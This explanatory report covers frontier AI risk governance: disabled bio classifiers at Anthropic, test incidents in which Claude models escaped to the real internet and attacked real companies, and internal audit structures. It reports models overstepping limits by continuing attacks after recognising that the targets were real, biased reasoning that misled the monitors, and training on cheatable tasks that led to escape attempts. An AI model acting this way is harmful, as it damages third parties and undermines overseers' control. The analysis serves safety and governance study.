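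METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research by then. The two opinions are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low and the company has time to strengthen its safeguards.

A threshold is a simple join, in which a measurement of the model leads to a decision about the system. It works only if people can tell when the model has reached it, and here the available measures showed different amounts of improvement. Mowshowitz reports that on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader capability index, it led by only 1.5 points, normally about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised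 Model 2 for internal work, in which case the broader index would understate its effect on research.

Anthropic had also changed the wording of its threshold for automated research since the February report. More precise wording can make a threshold easier to apply, and Mowshowitz considers the new version acceptable, though harder to understand. But a company that both measures its models and writes the threshold can respond to an awkward result by changing either how the model is used or the threshold itself. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to reinterpret a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's release decisions have been good so far, but would still hold the company to thresholds it now believes are mistaken, and would demand much stronger evidence for relaxing a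 threshold when a model is about to cross it.

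## Two failures at Anthropic in 2026: disabled classifiers and a test environment open to the internet

A risk rating that relies on a safeguard assumes that the safeguard is switched on. In 2026 Anthropic found two cases in which that assumption was false. For eleven months, the classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons had screened none of the traffic from contractors who help train its models. Anthropic also believed it had cut Claude models off from the internet during cybersecurity tests built by an outside firm, but the models could get online and broke into the systems of real organisations.

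### What Anthropic had tested

By February 2026 Anthropic had plenty of evidence that its classifiers were hard to bypass. Besides its own red-team tests, it ran a bounty programme that paid outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. In its company-wide risk report that month, Anthropic wrote that an average of more than 100 hackers had taken part each month. The company had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. Hackers and testers had reported some privately, and most of these seemed to make the model's answers worse. Anthropic had taken longer to fix the reported jailbreaks than it had hoped. It rated its models' contribution to the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

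Some of this evidence later looked weaker. In October 2026 Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the bounty hunters, using eight questions and three generations of its biological classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Hackers may therefore have reported few jailbreaks partly because people find them slowly.

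These tests all concerned requests that reached a classifier. Anthropic also kept track of customers who were exempt from the classifiers. A large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. A few hundred other users were also exempt, as were US government staff with high security clearances. To check that the classifiers worked wherever no exemption applied, Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts through its own platform and those of Amazon and Google.

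In its February report, Anthropic wrote that it would treat a period when its output classifiers were down and the model answered harmful requests as worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such outages to be rare, but the classifiers had already been off on the contractors' platforms for about nine months.

### One setting, two safeguards

AI companies pay people to talk to a model and judge its answers, then use those judgements in training. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's platforms for this work between May 2025 and April 2026, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic later acknowledged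 that such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor.

There were five times as many contractors as exemptions for the life sciences company, which Anthropic had vetted. But the February report omitted the contractors from its account of who could use Anthropic's models without classifiers.

The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and turned off the record of what they flagged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's disclosures, points out that traffic the classifiers would have flagged therefore never reached a reviewer.

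This was a common-cause failure of a safeguard and its alarm. An empty record of flags looks the same whether nobody has asked for anything dangerous or nobody has checked. A company has to count the exchanges it screens, as well as the ones it flags, to tell the difference. The absence of flags in 133 million exchanges would be informative only if those exchanges had been screened. Anthropic's identical test prompts would also have exposed the problem if it had sent them through the contractors' platforms.

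Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards plan described a further check, in which more powerful classifiers would look for jailbreaks offline, after the conversations had taken place. By February 2026 Anthropic had given this work a lower priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on. An offline check that did not depend on the faulty setting might have detected the contractors' traffic.

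In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### How a gap in coverage limits a good classifier

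The effect of a gap is easy to calculate if the uncovered traffic is as likely as the rest to contain bad requests:

Share of bad requests missed = 1 − coverage × effectiveness

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier screens 95% of traffic and stops 99% of the bad requests it screens. It stops 94.05% of all bad requests (0.95 × 0.99) and misses 5.95%. Unscreened traffic accounts for 5 percentage points of the misses, and the classifier's mistakes account for only 0.95. If engineers improve the classifier until it stops 99.9% of the bad requests it screens, its mistakes fall by nine tenths, but the system still misses about 5.1% of all bad requests.

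| Share of bad requests screened | Share of screened bad requests stopped | Share of all bad requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 5.95% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 5.1% |
| 99% | 99% | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 99% | 20.8% |

A company in this position would gain more by raising coverage from 95% to 99% than by making the classifier perfect, since even a perfect classifier would miss the 5% of bad requests that never reach it. More jailbreak tests would not reveal this gap, because the testers' requests all go through the classifier.

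The last row shows a case where bad requests are not evenly spread. If attackers learn that one platform has no classifier, they may move there, and a platform with 5% of the traffic could receive 20% of the bad requests. But if the contractors were nearly all honest, the platforms might have accounted for hardly any of the danger, even with a large share of the traffic. Anthropic could count the exchanges, but it also had to find out what people had asked in order to estimate the harm.

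### What the old conversations revealed

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful contained material that could have both harmful and legitimate uses.

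Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning relies on an assumption in Anthropic's February report that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a biological weapon. Anthropic admitted in the report that it could not confidently rule out a shorter route, such as getting a detailed plan in one session and carrying it out without further help.

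The review also depended on Sonnet 5 to find the conversations worth reading. If it overlooked some dangerous ones, reading those it had flagged would not reveal the mistake. A random sample of the others would not help much either. If 100 dangerous exchanges remained among 133 million, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. A better check would be to mix in conversations that experts already know to be dangerous and measure how many the model flags.

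The review found no serious misuse, but Anthropic did not return to its original rating of very low risk. It now considers the risk in February to have been low, because the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The classifiers' test results had not changed, but Anthropic had been wrong about where the classifiers were running. Discovering this made Anthropic think it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

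That revision was reasonable, because the rating has to allow for people who could have obtained access, and eleven months without known misuse are evidence only about the people who had it.

### Simulated targets and a real connection

The second failure began with the capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic uses to measure how well a model can attack computer systems. In these exercises, the model must retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine in a fictional network. Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, supplied some of the exercises. Claude was told in the instructions for Irregular's exercises that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

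Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the company's first account of the consequences. Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems during a test, and nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic would report first |
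| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its own records and stops all its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes its account |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports an incident in its own tests |
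| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces changes to its security and training |

The search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. Four of the six involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same company, whose name happened to match the fictional target's. The model obtained several hundred rows of the company's data. In each of these four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this did not make it stop.

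In another run, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company about which the model had no prior information, and Mythos 5 then gained access to more of that company's infrastructure. In the last of the six runs, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after determining that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

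Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published its account, and neither had noticed anything. Without the search, these incidents might have remained unknown.

### Why the first search missed an incident

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it used AI agents to find the relevant records. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that this search missed a set of tests that had also been connected to the internet. Staff found these tests in August while gathering records for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The tests included the January incident, in which the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

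The first search therefore had its own coverage problem. However carefully Anthropic examined the 141,006 runs, it could not have found an incident in a record outside that set.

The company then searched about 481 million records, including records from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and from the settings in which it trains models. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of that severity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could have run a search on this scale.

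Finding all four known incidents again is a useful but limited check. If each detection is independent, a search that detects half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that detects 80% would do so about 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than any incidents still undiscovered.

### The environment and the agreement behind it

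Anthropic ran these models without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its public products because it wanted to measure everything they could do. The company accepts that this is safe only if the test environment contains the model. Containment was meant to replace the missing safeguards, and it depended entirely on how someone had configured the machines.

Other features of the exercises made the problem worse. The instructions did not say which systems Claude was allowed to attack. In some runs the model could not reach its intended target, so it looked for another. The shared company name gave Opus 4.7 a reason to think it had found the right one.

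Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither firm knew about the connection until July, and either could have found it by checking every route to the internet before the tests began. Anthropic also told Claude that the test environment had no internet access, so the misunderstanding affected the model's behaviour as well as the machines it ran on.

The Nimrod's safety case failed in a similar way when the customer and the adviser relied on the manufacturer without reading its reports. Anthropic has decided to approach the repairs as if it alone had been responsible. This is a sensible rule for an organisation that depends on a supplier, because it keeps each side from assuming that the other will do part of the checking.

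### How much the models contributed

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written in their reasoning that the systems were part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' statements.

The company changed its mind after a series of experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and altered the evidence the model saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but went on attacking at much the same rate. The model stopped only when the evidence was conclusive. Anthropic also showed single results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context. These copies were much more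 likely to conclude that the system was real.

Anthropic now identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even if this could cause harm. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they were doing.

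Unlike Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real, but it assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued much less often. A clearer statement of which systems were in scope might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but would have been less likely to stop Mythos 5.

The experiments also weakened Anthropic's reason for "cautious optimism" in July, which was that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped by itself. When Anthropic restarted that model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack, so its stopping in the single recorded run was probably luck.

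In a simulated exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a separate simulation of the original incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the results may not predict how they would act on the real internet.

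The UK AI Security Institute's incident is further evidence that the open connection was only part of the problem. The institute had intentionally given the models internet access, so no one had mistaken an open connection for a closed one, and the models still attacked real targets. ai.rud.is reports that the institute ran one exercise 122 times in late July, and that a model took action against real targets in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These totals do not show which model was more dangerous, because that depends on how many runs each had.

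### Monitors that looked too late or in the wrong place

Each run that led to a break-in lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a monitor working in real time would have had hours to alert someone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

Anthropic's monitoring of other internal work was also uneven. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors checked 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools, and 0.02% of everything else. The blogger infers that the incidents occurred in the traffic checked at 0.2%, but that is a personal reading of the August report. Anthropic also disclosed that an unmonitored agent had deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive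 cluster. Staff discovered the deletion because the jobs had disappeared.

Mowshowitz uses the incidents to challenge the August report's claim that Anthropic would probably notice a seriously misaligned model. He writes as if all 141,006 runs had open internet access, but Anthropic says only that access was possible in those runs. His objection still applies to the runs that caused harm, because Anthropic didn't notice them until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

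Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. The cybersecurity classifiers on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that monitor its coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught all three, but Anthropic developed it after learning of the incidents, so this was an easier test.

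New monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation persuaded them too. This would have been a common-cause failure of the model and its monitors. Monitors that also received network traffic records would have had evidence independent of the model's account.

### Audits that gave no warning

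Anthropic's pre-release alignment audits had found milder forms of the same faults. Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details, and Fable 5 had persuaded itself to fix prices in a simulated business. But Anthropic acknowledges that the audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

One reason is that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such tests, but expects that other gaps remain. A good audit result is evidence about the situations the auditors thought to include. In this case, an error in the set-up created a more revealing test than any of theirs.

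In February Anthropic had listed some discoveries that would cast doubt on its risk assessment. One was an audited model unexpectedly attempting something egregiously misaligned that could substantially increase the risk from one of the assessment's eight pathways to catastrophe. The incidents do not clearly fit this description, because they occurred during pre-release testing and the models kept to their assigned exercises. They still contributed to Anthropic's decision to raise its rating of misalignment risk to "low" in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

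The company has not found a single cause in the models' training. It suspects training tasks that a model can complete by cheating, and tested this by training a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The results support the general explanation but do not establish what went wrong with Mythos 5.

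Human reviewers had also weakened the checks on training. Anthropic's automated monitors had correctly flagged some faulty tasks, but reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left the tasks in use. A test of the monitors alone would have counted those warnings as successes.

### The changes announced on 31 August

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It built a classifier that monitors for attempts by a model to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and paused some training for several weeks while it added similar monitoring to it.

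Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to adopt a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. Most address a specific weakness in the earlier tests.

| Weakness | New practice |
|---|---|
| Neither firm had confirmed that the environment was closed | Verify the configuration before every evaluation, and have a supervised model look for ways out |
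| The instructions stated something false about the internet | Tell the model what it must not do, instead of describing what it cannot do |
| The instructions did not limit the targets | State which systems and actions are in scope |
| Some models could not reach their intended target | Confirm that the exercise has a solution |
| Staff reviewed most records only afterwards, and only a sample | Monitor every run continuously, and stop it if the model leaves the permitted scope |

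The statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone misconfigures the environment. Replacing it with "You should not access the internet", which would still apply, takes almost no effort. Mythos 5's behaviour suggests that a model may not always obey, so the instruction is useful only as one safeguard among several.

In OpenAI's July incident, the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open. Checking the configuration would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but might not have prevented OpenAI's, so Anthropic also set its own models to search for weaknesses in the software that isolates them.

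Only a few months earlier, in April, the company had moved about 150 product engineers to work on improving security, reliability and privacy, and had postponed most new product features. By the company's own account, that work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Like the contractors' platforms in the February risk report, the evaluations were outside what people had decided to examine.

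### Questions from Congress

Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, led a demand for information about the incidents on 10 August, and Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office listed questions that the company had not fully answered: which models, dates and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, whether Anthropic could affirm that there had been only three incidents, and whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that something like this might happen.

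The letter also asks for the instructions Anthropic gave the models and for details of one model's attempt to obtain money during a test. Anthropic has since made some of this information public by releasing a lightly redacted record of the Mythos 5 run and disclosing the fourth incident.

The question about the scope of the search was especially important because an outsider cannot interpret "three incidents in 141,006 runs" as a failure rate without knowing how Anthropic chose the runs and which ones it left out. The question about warnings helps identify what the company needed to fix. If someone had foreseen the problem, the company needed a better way to get the warning to a person who could stop the tests. Otherwise, it needed a better way to look for hazards.

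### Two false assumptions

In the contractors' case, Anthropic had measured its classifiers carefully but was wrong about where they were running. It controlled the setting, the platforms and the risk report, so it could have discovered the gap on its own. The missing record of flags made the gap harder to notice, because anyone looking for signs of trouble would have found none.

The cybersecurity tests relied on an assumption shared by Anthropic and Irregular. Each firm could easily have taken the other's confidence as confirmation, but two organisations that have not checked the same fact provide no more evidence than one. The firms needed to set out in their agreement who would test the connection and when, and who would see the result before the models started.

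A simple test could have exposed each problem. Anthropic could have used the contractors' platforms to send a request that its classifiers should block, and either firm could have tried to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. These checks would have taken far less work than the months of jailbreak testing or the search of 481 million records. They would have needed repeating, because settings can change after a test.

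The two failures affected the risk estimates differently. The classifier gap removed the usual protection against a known danger, so Anthropic could correct the estimate by adding the missing platforms and examining their traffic. The open test environment also revealed model behaviour that Anthropic had not expected from its audits. Closing the connection removes that route to harm, but Anthropic cannot infer from that fix how the same models would behave the next time a safeguard is missing.

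## Who inside an AI company combines the evidence

The gap on the contractors' platforms lasted because nobody at Anthropic connected what its different teams knew. In other large companies too, lawyers, engineers, security staff and compliance officers each manage part of the risk, and without coordination they can duplicate one another's work and still leave gaps. Most listed companies divide risk management according to the three lines model, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies to AI companies.

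The first line consists of the teams that build and sell the product, who are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line, usually a risk function, gives those teams expert help and also monitors and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, takes no part in the core work and tells the board of directors whether the company's risk management is effective. At an AI company, the first line would include the engineers who build and test a classifier. A risk group in the second line would judge what their results mean for the whole system, and internal auditors would check that the group received the results it needed.

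Schuett distinguishes internal audit in this sense from any audit by a company's own staff. A red team may work for the manager who wants to release the model, whereas internal auditors typically report to the board's audit committee.

### A failed test on its way to a decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will release a model only if its classifier stops 95% of dangerous requests. Engineers test it on 1,000 dangerous requests. In 950, the user asks directly, and the classifier stops 931, or 98%. In the other 50, the user spreads the request over several messages, and the classifier stops only 30, or 60%. Overall it stops 961, or 96.1%, so it passes. But an attacker who learns of the weakness will spread every request over several messages and get through 40% of the time.

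The engineers can fix the classifier, ask for a delay or report the weakness. But they have a release date to meet, and they could honestly record a pass based on the 96.1%. If they report only that figure, nobody outside the team will learn about the 60%.

If they do report the weakness, the risk group has to work out what it means for the system. It needs to know how easily users could discover the technique, whether monitoring would catch them after a few attempts, and how much the answers would help them. The assessment can also fail at this step, because the group may have only two days before the release or may assume that monitoring covers the gap without checking that it is switched on.

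An executive then weighs the group's advice against the drawbacks of a delay. Releasing the model against that advice can be legitimate if the executive understands the risk and has the authority to accept it. A presentation that shows only "96.1%, pass" doesn't give the executive enough information to make that choice.

Internal auditors would normally get involved later. They might take 20 failed tests from the engineers' records and find that only 12 reached the person who approved the release. The board would then know that two in five of these warnings were lost. This would be too late for the first release, but it could protect the next one. The auditors would miss the problem if the engineers had never recorded the 60% result as a failure.

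### What 12 companies have promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave each company a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons.

| Area | Median score | Score for a company that copied the best commitment on every criterion |
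|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap between the median and the best available practice is widest for governance. The researchers suggest this is because companies can copy governance from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still developing. If so, most companies could improve their governance a great deal without waiting for new research.

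Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. Only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Many frameworks left it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it, and used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

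These scores measure what companies have written down. A company may have internal auditors and not mention them, or promise a procedure and neglect it. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, while its biological classifiers were switched off on the contractors' platforms. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They also measured the companies against a risk management framework that SaferAI itself had proposed.

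Still, outsiders can learn from a low score that they have little to hold the company to. The scores are now most useful as a baseline, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all since published new or revised frameworks.

### How Anthropic reaches a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the most detailed procedure of the three. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the company-wide risk report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment plans can go ahead.

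The people who approve the report then send it, with their decisions and the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that elects most of the board. Including the criticism is valuable because a colleague's objection to the 96.1% in the invented example would reach the directors even if the report's drafters had rejected it, though normally only after the decision.

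The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the decision depends heavily on the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already create. That argument could justify a release even when the absolute risk is high, so it makes sense to require approval from people outside management. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest requiring the board's approval for every model above a certain capability level. They think this would add little burden and make the company noticeably more accountable.

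In April, Anthropic also gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewer, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic must brief the trust regularly as well.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide on releases, settles how to interpret the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources and receives reports of possible violations. In the three lines model, the officer is closest to the head of the second line, but may find it hard to challenge a release after approving it. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting staff report a violation to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member must be among the recipients. The board also receives quarterly updates on such reports. Anthropic does not state in the policy what happens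 if the officer and the chief executive disagree about a release.

The policy makes much weaker provision for a third line. Anthropic promises to review its implementation of the policy regularly, but does not specify who will carry out these reviews or whether they will report to the board. A review of the policy's first year found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a better way to track its compliance. Because a review like this compares the company's conduct with its written rules, it would have been less likely to reveal the gap on the contractors' platforms.

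Anthropic also lets many of its staff check the argument. At least 200 employees receive the complete risk report, and everyone with regular clearance receives a version with few redactions. An engineer who works on a platform might notice that the report omits it. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the complete report, but Anthropic narrowed access to protect sensitive information as the company grew.

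Anthropic aims by January 2027 to be keeping central records of all its critical AI development work and using AI to search them for problems. It published this goal partly to get departments under different managers to work together. The records could help reviewers find an activity that a risk report omits, if someone has recorded it.

### When a finding has an automatic consequence

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. According to Williams and Freund, one reason it gave was that the commitment discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

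If a conclusion automatically stops a release, the people who combine the evidence come under pressure to reach a different one. They can write more freely when the conclusion has no fixed consequence, but managers can then read that the risk is high and go ahead anyway. A second line is meant to ease the first problem by separating the people who judge the risk from those who lose out if the release is delayed.

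Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises nobody will keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has a clearer second line on paper. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do. If the model crosses a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which joins evidence about safeguards to an assessment of system-level risk. It lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, and gives the evidence that those safeguards work and an estimate of the remaining risk.

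A Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The group cannot block a release, because the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. Management appoints the group's members for one year at a time.

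The board can reverse management's decision. According to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. But in the invented example, the directors would have to hear about the 60% before they could use these powers.

The group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

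Google DeepMind reveals less about who decides. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, and can be released externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The company does not identify this function, and the framework's section on governance is one paragraph long. The newsletter frontierrisk calls that section thin in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

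Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council made up of senior Google managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes another council, led by the company's chief operating officer and a vice-president, that evaluates research and projects. An outsider cannot tell from these documents which body would receive the failed classifier test.

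| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who challenges the assessment | Colleagues, and usually outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed governance function |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person | Launch Review forum, for model releases |
| What directors do | Receive the report and criticism after approval, and must approve some reports | Can review, delay or reverse a decision | Some sit on the AGI Futures Council |

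When Google DeepMind's assessors estimate the remaining risk, they may consider how likely it is that someone will circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards. This is directly relevant to Anthropic's disabled classifiers. An assessor who took deactivation seriously would have to ask how the company would know if a safeguard was off.

### The case for internal audit

Schuett argues that internal auditors could identify ineffective risk practices and give the board a more accurate picture than it gets from managers. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. This is weak evidence about AI because well-run companies may be more likely both to have good auditors and to prevent fraud. Fraud is also common enough to count, unlike the catastrophes frontier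 AI companies are trying to prevent.

The stronger argument comes from what auditors would examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares several possible scopes.

| What the auditors examine | How quickly their findings become outdated | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, such as whether classifiers reliably block harmful answers | Quickly | High | High |
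| The surrounding system, such as access controls, logs and monitoring | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance, such as who can delay or overrule a release | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three together | Slowly | High | Medium |

An audit of the surrounding system would have been appropriate for the failure on the contractors' platforms, because an auditor with a complete list of platforms could have sent a test request through each one without any expertise in training models.

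Audits of models need AI safety specialists, who are scarce, but people with ordinary experience of auditing computer security can do much of the work on the surrounding system, so a company could start there despite the shortage. Some questions need both kinds of knowledge, such as whether a test of a model measures the danger it is supposed to. An auditor who cannot judge this may only confirm that the test took place, as auditors of British military safety cases did before the Nimrod inquiry.

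Delay is a more serious problem. Major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between one annual audit and the next. More frequent audits would keep up better but would take more time from the engineers and safety staff who answer the auditors' questions. The implementation paper recommends different schedules for different subjects, so a company might, for example, check its platforms continuously and its decision-making procedures once a year.

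Auditors may also come to serve the senior managers they are supposed to check. Reporting to the board reduces this danger but does not remove it, especially in a company whose founders dominate. As a compromise, a chief audit executive inside the company could direct specialists from outside. Employees can see the most sensitive material, and the outsiders depend less on the company for their careers. Limiting each auditor's access to what they need would reduce the risk of leaks, but an auditor who sees too little can come to depend on managers' summaries.

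### Structures that would connect the evidence to the decision

The failures in aviation and at Anthropic point to four structures besides internal audit. AI companies have tried parts of all four.

| Structure | In place or tried at an AI company | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| A named risk owner for the whole system | Anthropic and OpenAI identify the executives who decide | Personal accountability for the risk itself, as British military duty holders have |
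| A register of assumptions | OpenAI has committed to recording conditions that could undermine its justification for accepting a risk | An owner and a repeated test for every assumption |
| A duty to reassess after a change | All three companies have rules for reassessing more capable models | An automatic alert to risk staff when anyone changes a safeguard or adds a platform |
| A channel that can stop a release | OpenAI has paused training and internal access to a model | Board approval for every release above a set level of capability |

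Naming the person who decides is the easiest of these, but it helps only if that person is responsible for the whole system. Anthropic's officer is responsible for implementing a policy. A company could comply with its policy and still run a dangerous system if the policy left something out. A risk owner would have to answer for the contractors' platforms whether or not the policy mentioned them, so they would have more reason to ask what was missing.

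A register of assumptions would help the risk owner ask whether each assumption still holds. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning may no longer hold. OpenAI does not specify who checks for those conditions. A complete register entry for the assumption that classifiers screen every platform might name the safeguards team, require it to send a daily test request that the classifiers should block through each platform, and direct it to suspend any platform that answers the request.

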